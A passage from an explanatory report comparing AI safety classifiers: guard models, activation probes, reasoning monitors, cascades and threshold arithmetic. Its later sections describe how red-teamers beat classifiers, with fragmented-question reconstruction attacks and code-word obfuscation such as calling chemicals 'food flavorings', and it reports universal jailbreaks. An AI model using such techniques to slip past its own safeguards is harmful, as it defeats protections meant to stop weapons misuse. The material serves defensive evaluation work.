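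LLaDA-Guard's average F1 across six test sets was 84.9, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8, but its confidence was more reliable. The average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy was 8.75 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. It also let through 88% of harmless requests that contained alarming phrases, while WildGuard let through 77%. But Llama Guard 3, an ordinary guard model, let through 95%, so predicting the text isn't the only way to avoid blocking these requests.

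The method is harder to justify for requests than for answers. When Lek and colleagues made the same model predict a verdict directly, F1 fell by 8 to 9 points on the two sets of answers, but by less than 2 points on each of the three sets of requests. Even these differences may exaggerate the method's benefit, since they had trained the model to reconstruct text. By default, LLaDA-Guard makes three estimates under each of two assumptions, so it needs six passes, while an ordinary guard model can score its verdict in one.

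### Reasoning models that read the policy

The designs described so far learn their rules in training, so changing the policy may require retraining. A reasoning model can instead read the policy along with each request. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download. The operator supplies a written policy and the text to classify. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy, then gives a label. The operator can read this reasoning and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

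In OpenAI's hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and scored a point only if it got every one right:

| Model | All policies right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores understate how accurately the models judge individual policies. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. The table also shows that special training matters more than size for this task. The 20-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-5 and far better than the model six times its size that lacked this training.

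OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, particularly for complex risks. It also says that the reasoning takes so much time and computation that it is hard to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore runs smaller classifiers before its Safety Reasoner, much as it does in ChatGPT agent. In some cases it also lets the conversation continue while the Safety Reasoner works, and intervenes later if necessary.

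Only this design can make the mistake of reasoning from a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the operator's policy. An auditor may spot this by reading the reasoning, but couldn't from a score alone. But a label with reasons gives the operator no obvious threshold to adjust, so making the classifier stricter usually means rewriting the policy.

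### Probes

A probe classifies a request from the main model's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If x is the list of activations at one layer of the model, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · x + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, let x be (2, −1, 0.5), w be (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b be −0.4. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, so p is about 0.60. A real probe does the same with several thousand activations. Training consists of finding the weights that best separate labelled harmful requests from harmless ones, and a few hundred examples can be enough.

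The request has one list of activations for each token, so the probe also needs a way to combine them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic linear probe averages them, which causes trouble with long inputs. Suppose 50 suspicious tokens each score 4 and all others score −1. In a request of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and p is 0.82. In a document of 10,000 tokens with the same 50 suspicious ones, the average is about −0.98 and p is 0.27.

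Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind fixed much of this by using the probe's highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging. Cunningham and colleagues average over a short sliding window, so that it takes a suspicious passage, not just one odd token, to trigger a flag. Both teams also combine probes with a second classifier.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests on cyberattack requests, the best probes were about as accurate as prompting the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The main model has to read the request before a probe can classify it, so a probe doesn't save that computation as a separate classifier can, but it can still stop the request before the answer begins.

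Larger probes can also keep track of a long conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running memory at every token. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from conversations in which AI agents carried out computer tasks. Because each passage had its own label, the probe could learn to flag a harmful request but not the model's refusal that followed. The team compared the probe with a text classifier based on the language model Kimi K3, setting both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the text classifier caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra GPU slowed the service's output by 0.6%.

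The probe's advantage over the text classifier is probably smaller in practice. A language model labelled the passages, and the probe learned from labels made the same way as the test labels. The labelling procedure also left out passages without a clear label, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

Like the other designs, probes can mistake alarming language for harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On new pairs, the probes did much better than a text-only classifier, so they had learned more than a list of words. But on another test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

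Retraining for every new model, as OpenAI does, may not always be necessary. Tsatsos applied unchanged probes to later models that developers had trained from the same base model. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but even a turn of 35 degrees leaves about 82% of the separation along the old direction. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. An operator would still have to check the threshold, because all the scores can shift without changing the ranking. The result is not evidence about a successor trained from scratch.

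Some probes read every layer. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) follow how a request's score changes from the first layer to the last, on the theory that disguised harm becomes clearer at deeper layers. Their probe, HERALD, takes up 262 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a guard model with 7 billion parameters. With its best main model, HERALD averaged 89.3 across eight test sets. Mohammad and Bayazıt give 87.8 for the best guard model, but the eight scores they list for it average 90.3, so HERALD came second. HERALD beat all four guard models on a set of disguised attacks, but only with one of the four main models tested. Coming this close with almost no extra computing resources is still a good result for an operator who already runs the main model.

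### Training from written rules

All of these designs except clustering and models that read the policy need labelled examples, but real traffic contains few harmful requests. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a solution in which a language model generates the examples from a classifier constitution. Astroware used the same approach for HaloGuard and published far more detail. The steps below use arson, which falls under Astroware's policy on violence, as the main example.

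The classifier's constitution has to describe what to allow as well as what to block. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. HaloGuard's constitution has 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The entry for arson lists words that criminals and professionals share, such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". It also names the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, including fire investigation and fire-science teaching.

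For each harmful subcategory, a model writes pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful one might be "How do I burn down a building without leaving evidence?" and the harmless one "How do investigators detect an accelerant?" Both share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so the classifier can tell them apart only by their purpose. Generated requests tend to be tidier than real ones, so Astroware has its model imitate the length and tone of real requests.

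Of HaloGuard's 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful and 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden subject. The remaining 17% are mostly everyday requests, which keep the classifier from flagging anything unfamiliar as harmful. Anthropic likewise added a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor.

**Training data should include rewordings and translations.** Both companies rewrite examples in the style of known evasion attempts and translate them into other languages. Developers must make the same changes to harmless examples as to harmful ones. An early version of HaloGuard had translations of harmful requests only, so it learned to treat other scripts as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

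Balancing the translations did not fully solve the problem. The smaller HaloGuard still flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in European languages and Hebrew. Astroware attributes this to too few harmful training examples in the first two groups. However, its figures show an even smaller share of harmful examples for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where HaloGuard flagged only 22.5% of harmless requests. Translation quality could be another cause, but it is difficult to check. A model Astroware used to verify Amharic translations rejected 29 out of 30 accurate ones.

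Training a generative guard model means making the correct label more probable. The penalty for each token of the label is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes change the model most. Training took eight hours on two GPUs for the smaller HaloGuard and 31 hours for the larger one.

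Before training, the developer sets some examples aside for testing. Both examples in a pair have to go in the same set, either training or test. If the classifier trained on the arsonist's request and was then tested on the investigator's question, its score could partly reflect having trained on similar material. HaloGuard's developers also keep all translations and rewordings of a pair in the same set.

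**Inspecting the errors.** Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with public test sets. It judged that HaloGuard was wrong in 648 and the test label was wrong in 731, and it left 41 undecided. It blamed the test label for 77% of the apparent misses, such as a request for a joke about men that the test counted as harmful, but for only 3% of the false positives. After these corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. Since Astroware judged the cases by HaloGuard's own constitution, the lower figure measures how well the classifier follows its own rules. An operator with different rules might agree with the test labels more often.

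The remedy for a false positive depends on the kind of request the classifier flagged. If it flagged a fire investigator's question, the training data needs more harmless examples about arson. If it flagged somebody who wants to "kill it in the market", the data needs more figures of speech, and if it flagged a recipe, the data needs more everyday requests.

Some errors come from the constitution itself. When the supposedly harmless examples for a policy keep turning into usable instructions, Astroware takes this as a sign that the policy is badly written, not just that the data need cleaning. The developer then corrects the rule, generates new examples and trains again. Anthropic followed this method when it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules in August 2026. It also lets developers add newly discovered attacks without waiting for enough real examples to accumulate.

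### Which design to use

Developers of all the designs except clustering have reported F1 scores on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, and most have also used ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot:

| Classifier | Design | OpenAI moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, 4 billion parameters | Generative guard model | 87.4 | 84.5 |
| HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | Generative guard model | 83.7 | 83.5 |
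| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Reasoning model | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion | Scores the text itself | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| HERALD, on its best main model | Probe | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | Small encoder | 69.0 | Not reported |

The small HaloGuard outperformed a reasoning model about 25 times its size, which fits OpenAI's warning that a classifier trained for the task can beat a model that reads the policy. Small differences in this table mean little, because the developers ran their own tests and some had an advantage. OpenAI gave its model the company's own policies for the moderation data, and Astroware used the training portion of ToxicChat as a source of realistic phrasing.

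The choice of classifier depends on more than accuracy. A service that reaches its main model through another company's interface usually cannot see the activations, so it cannot use probes. A service whose rules change every week may prefer a reasoning model even if a trained classifier would make fewer mistakes.

| Design | A good choice when | A poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic clusters | The service needs topic labels and has no labelled examples | The decision depends on the user's purpose |
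| Small encoder | Every request needs a verdict within milliseconds, on modest hardware | Harmful requests often come inside long stories, or the categories change |
| Generative guard model | The operator wants a ready-made verdict and category, and can run a second model on every request | Many users write in languages for which the model has a high false positive rate |
| Guard model that scores the text itself | Reliable confidence matters, especially for judging answers | The service has too much traffic for several passes per request |
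| Reasoning model with a written policy | The policy changes often, or a small number of suspicious requests need a careful second look | All traffic has to go through it, or the operator already has tens of thousands of good labelled examples |
| Probe | The operator runs the main model and wants to screen every token at little cost | The operator has no access to activations, or replaces the main model often with unrelated ones |

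## Setting the threshold and combining classifiers

The right threshold for a classifier depends on how rare harmful requests are and how serious each kind of error is. When very few requests are harmful, a single classifier can rarely catch most of them without also blocking many more harmless ones. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run several classifiers in sequence.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

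Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The classifier flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged requests are harmful, so the precision is about 1.9%. If the service refused every flagged request, it would refuse about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one.

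If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The same classifier can look excellent or useless depending on π:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

Test sets often contain a large share of harmful requests, so precision measured on them is a poor estimate of precision on real traffic. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, this classifier would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests for half of its flags to be correct.

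### Adding a second stage

In a cascade, the service sends the 5,095 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier before it refuses any of them. Suppose this second stage confirms the flag for 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| After the second stage | 90 | 100 | 47% |

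The slower, second-stage classifier has to read only about 0.5% of the traffic. Because it can remove flags but not add any, recall falls from 95% to 90%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Each flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by the classifier's recall divided by its false positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies them by 0.95/0.005 = 190, which gives about 1 to 53. The second stage multiplies them by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, which gives about 0.9 to 1.

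This only works if the second stage's rates hold for the requests that reach it, and they often don't. The first classifier has already wrongly flagged the 5,000 harmless requests, so they will include many from fire investigators, toxicology students and others whose questions sound dangerous. A classifier that flags 2% of ordinary harmless requests might flag 20% of these. The cascade would then produce 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, and its precision would be 8% instead of 47%.

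Correlated errors affect recall differently. If both classifiers miss the same disguised requests, the second stage will confirm nearly all the harmful ones the first stage caught, and recall will stay close to 95%. But the cascade, which was built to remove false alarms, will also remove fewer of them. An operator should measure the second stage on requests the first stage has flagged, because a general sample will usually make its false positive rate look too low.

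### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the request costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)F. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful.

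The rule requires true probabilities, and a classifier's scores may be far from them. It is safer to try several thresholds on labelled requests and add up the costs. The following figures are invented, again with 100 harmful requests in a million. The cost columns count a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and all counts are rounded:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 100 | Cost if it counts 1,000 | Cost if it counts 10,000 |
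|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (recall 80%, false positive rate 0.05%) | 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 20,500 | 200,500 |
| Middle (95%, 0.5%) | 5 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| Low (99%, 2%) | 1 | 20,000 | 20,100 | 21,000 | 30,000 |

Each threshold is the best choice in one of the three cost columns. Lowering the threshold from high to middle prevents 15 misses and adds 4,500 false alarms, or 300 for each miss prevented. Lowering it from middle to low adds 3,750 false alarms for each miss prevented. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as preventing another miss is worth the added false alarms.

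Nobody can reliably quantify the harm from helping someone build a biological weapon, so developers tend to fix one error rate and accept the other that results. OpenAI accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic instead fixed the refusal rate, setting their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

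A limit on refusals is easy to apply because nobody has to label the conversations. But the refusal rate on real traffic can differ from the limit. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues set to a 0.1% refusal rate refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic. The company could have lowered both thresholds without exceeding the 0.1% limit.

In a cascade, each stage needs its own threshold. A false alarm in the first stage only uses extra computing time, so F is small there and, by the rule above, the threshold should be low.

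### The safety margin

When missing a harmful request is much worse than blocking a harmless one, the best threshold is far below 50%, and the service deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin. With a threshold of 1 in 1,001, for example, it blocks a request that has only a 2% chance of being harmful.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the table of invented figures, moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops four more harmful requests and 15,000 more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier or more information about the user.

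A margin also gives some protection against rewording. If a harmful request scores 0.6 in plain words and 0.3 when reworded to disguise it, the disguised version gets past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2.

OpenAI appears to have made a trade of this kind between two of its 2026 models. OpenAI reports that on SecureBio's test, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If 1 in 1,000 such biology requests were harmful, the newer system would refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. The threshold explains only part of the change, because OpenAI also trained the newer model itself to resist attacks better.

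The margin doesn't have to be the same for everyone. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from them. A stricter boundary is easier to justify for groups that send a larger share of harmful requests. If 1% of a group's requests are harmful, the classifier from the first example has a precision of 66% for that group, compared with 1.9% for the service as a whole. Being strict with that group stops far fewer harmless requests for each harmful one.

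### Why Anthropic stopped screening requests and answers separately

Anthropic reports that its original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, one for requests and one for answers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Testers in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain.

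Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses, both of which arose because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. In reconstruction attacks, testers scattered fragments of a harmful question through harmless material, such as computer code, and had the main model reassemble them. The request classifier received the question only in fragments. In obfuscation attacks, testers had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", and the answer classifier did not have the request that explained the substitutions.

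These disguises can make the main model's answers much worse. The team tested two attacks of this general type on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. The lower score is reassuring, but the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that degrade the answers less.

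The exchange classifier that replaced the pair addresses both weaknesses. A scattered question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put it together in its answer, and a code word is easier to interpret next to the request that introduced it. The team had the standard request classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, keep reading as the answer appeared, which didn't need a special training method.

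To compare the systems, the team gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a single technique that got all eight answered. A language model graded the answers against a list of the important details in an unguarded model's answer. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five questions answered with at least half of these details.

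The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of such vulnerabilities and made the most powerful attacks harder to find. Four of the 13 techniques that defeated the older pair worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of those four. Only one technique that worked on all eight questions defeated the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The systems protected different main models, but the team believes this made little difference because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

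### Making the system cheaper

To reduce the compute used by the exchange classifier, the team turned it into a cascade. A model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier screened every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. If running the larger classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes about 0.33 and the second about 0.10. The small model therefore accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, because it processed every exchange.

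The cascade cost less than a fifth as much to run as the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the second-stage classifier's newer model and more efficient software, which would have cut the cost to a third even without the first stage.

The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the team replaced it with a probe, which reuses the main model's activations. Using Google's Gemma 3 models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

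A probe that runs while the answer appears is difficult to train because it has to score every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout it. The team therefore weighted each position in the text in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's smoothed score. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, but training penalizes it heavily for a confident flag in a harmless exchange.

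The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small first-stage model and almost as well as the larger classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which makes it better suited to the first stage than to the last.

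### Combining the two scores

In many cascades, the second stage makes the final decision alone. The final Constitutional Classifiers++ system instead combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are logits, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A logit is 0 when p is 50% and positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 90% and the larger classifier gives 20%. Their logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the final score is 0.55 × 2.20 − 0.45 × 1.39 = 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of about 64%. The threshold still determines whether the service blocks the exchange, but a low score from the larger classifier doesn't automatically clear it.

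Combining scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did, and adding the probe reduced successful attacks more than adding the smaller classifier. The team chose the weights for these comparisons on the same attacks it used to measure the results, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably matters little, because equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

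The team then ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, where its verdicts did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so nearly all the remaining cost comes from running the larger classifier on that 5.5%. On the scale used above, the cost falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the team reports. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

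### What the red-teaming showed

The four versions compare as follows:

| Version | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 |
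| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 |

The final system clearly costs less, but how much it reduces refusals depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Anthropic says it refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original classifiers, based on a rate of 0.05% compared with 0.38% in 2025. The older pair of classifiers in the table is a later version, and the reduction from that version is only about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions just before it, though the measurements come from different periods.

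The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7, so finding one is no evidence that the final system is stronger. Even at the older pair's rate, they would have found only about 3.7. The results do suggest that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its classifiers use without making them noticeably easier to defeat.

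Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no technique that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Bounty testers had found no such technique against the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system could have similar weaknesses that nobody had found by January 2026, when the paper appeared.

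Some of the weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues found were bugs in the surrounding software rather than errors in the classifiers' judgement. Because these bugs could work as jailbreaks on their own, the team recommends testing the whole system end to end. This is particularly important for a cascade, where a request may skip a check if one stage fails to pass it on.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

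OpenAI also puts a fast classifier before a slower one, but its fast classifier identifies the subject of a conversation, while Anthropic's detects signs of harm. Someone trying to evade a topic classifier has to hide the subject, and giving an innocent-sounding purpose doesn't help. The drawback is that the slower model has to process every biology conversation the classifier recognises, including ordinary ones.

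OpenAI published recall figures of 96.0% and 83.8% for ChatGPT agent's two classifiers. If both figures held for dangerous biology requests and the classifiers' errors were independent, the whole monitor would have a recall of 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, and would miss about one in five of those requests.

This is only a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different test material. The topic classifier's recall for dangerous requests could be higher or lower than its recall for biology in general. The reasoning model would probably do better on plainly worded requests than on the hard cases in its test, but it might do worse on attacks nobody has tried yet.

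The main model is another layer of protection. Without the monitor, the model behind ChatGPT agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time on difficult requests written by biologists who were trying to defeat it. If its failures were unrelated to the monitor's, about 2.4% of dangerous requests would get past both. The true figure is probably higher, since a disguise that works on the model may also work on the monitor. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training the model and the classifiers separately.

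In 2026, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's activations to the first tier for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. It kept the existing classifier, and it sends a conversation to the reasoning model if any of the classifiers flags it. If two classifiers each missed 4% of biology content independently, only 0.16% would get past both. False alarms also add up, but they matter little in a first stage.

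OpenAI also began to publish the recall of the whole monitor, which removes the need to multiply rates from different tests:

| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures are not comparable with the 80% estimate for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI used new test material. They do show that errors on requests and answers can overlap strongly. If the three columns describe the same conversations, and misses on requests and answers were independent, overall recall would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity. The actual figure for cybersecurity is less than one percentage point higher than for answers alone. Checking requests may still be useful because it can stop some attacks earlier, but it catches few that the check on answers would miss.

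Recall on a fixed test set doesn't show how the monitor performs against someone who keeps trying to evade it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on a set of cybersecurity tasks, from 83.6% solved to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% with the same jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that attack no longer worked.

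Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. They had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the exact policy and the reasoning model's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the techniques they reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

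GPT-6 Astra kept the two tiers, and in OpenAI's tests its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for the older GPT-5.5. The main model improved far more. On recorded attacks involving the most dangerous biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% without any classifiers and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. This comparison overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat its earlier models.

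The classifiers still mattered for the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio tested the model before it came out in November and reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that, with the biological classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading safety screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

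## Measuring accuracy on known test sets and real traffic

Developers need to measure a classifier on both labeled test requests and real traffic. Test sets contain plenty of harmful requests but don't resemble what users actually send. Real traffic contains too few harmful requests to reveal many that the classifier misses.

### Three sets of test requests

The test requests should come in three separate sets, since each answers a different question. For a classifier meant to stop phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), they might look like this:

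| Test set | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Write an email that poses as a bank and asks for the customer's password | What share of harmful requests does the classifier catch? |
| Harmless but close in subject | Write a staff handout on spotting fake bank emails | Does the classifier react to the purpose or only to the subject? |
| Ordinary traffic | Write an invitation to a retirement party | How many users will it get in the way of? |

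Merging the two harmless sets produces a false positive rate that matches neither set and may not match real traffic. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless requests about phishing and 0.1% of ordinary ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its false positive rate is about 10%. If only 1% of harmless requests in real use concern phishing, the overall rate in real use is about 0.3%. A security trainer would care about the 20% rate, while the manager of the whole service would care about the 0.3% rate.

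Results on the harmful set should include recall for each category as well as overall. A classifier with 95% overall recall could miss every request in a category that makes up 5% of the set.

### What an F1 score hides

Most published comparisons of guard models report F1, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If TP is the number of harmful requests that the classifier catches, this is the same as 2TP / (2TP + misses + false alarms). Misses and false alarms enter the formula in the same way, so two very different classifiers can have the same score. Here are two invented ones, each tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests:

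| | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient classifier | 172 | 12 | 0.90 |
| Strict classifier | 10 | 210 | 0.90 |

At these rates, the lenient classifier would wrongly flag 12,000 of every million harmless requests and the strict one 210,000. Few homework services could use the strict one, and the lenient one would be poor at catching requests for help with weapons.

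F1 also depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set. A classifier that flags every request has an F1 of 0.95 on a set that is 90% harmful, 0.67 on one that is half harmful, and 0.002 on one where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

Averaging F1 over several test sets hides even more. When Zaratiana and colleagues let GLiGuard's checks for harm category and evasion technique override its basic verdict, average F1 over five sets rose only from 87.0 to 87.3. But F1 rose by 3.5 points on HarmBench, which consists mostly of clearly harmful requests, and fell by 6.1 points on OpenAI's moderation data.

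### Scores on the public test sets

Five public sets appear in many of the 2026 comparisons. OpenAI's moderation data and ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot questions, contain many unclear cases. Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 covers a wide range of harm categories. HarmBench consists of requests written to attack models, and WildGuardTest mixes harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised. The table gives F1 out of 100:

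| Classifier | Parameters | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 4 billion | 87.4 | 84.5 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 96.2 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8 billion | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 74.1 | 71.5 | 86.3 | 98.7 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 68.8 | 68.9 | 86.1 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 72.1 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 98.9 | 88.9 |
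| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 81.0 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 69.0 | Not reported | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 73.5 | 51.3 | 70.6 | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 80.5 | 72.9 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 54.3 |

GLiGuard's scores come from Zaratiana and colleagues, and the rest come from *HaloGuard 1.0*. The two papers report identical scores for the six rival models they share, so the second paper is not an independent check on the first. HaloGuard's lead also comes from its own developer's tests.

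The ranking depends heavily on the test. Qwen3Guard has a perfect score on HarmBench and the lowest score in the table on OpenAI's moderation data. ShieldGemma is last on HarmBench but beats Qwen3Guard by almost 12 points on the moderation data. HarmBench no longer distinguishes the better models, since six of the nine score between 98.7 and 100.

A model's average score also depends on which test sets are included. PolyGuard averages 87.0 over the seven sets in *HaloGuard 1.0* and 89.4 over the five that Zaratiana and colleagues used. The second average is higher mostly because it leaves out ToxicChat. A buyer should look at the score on the test set closest to their own traffic and ignore the average.

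### Why the scores do not transfer

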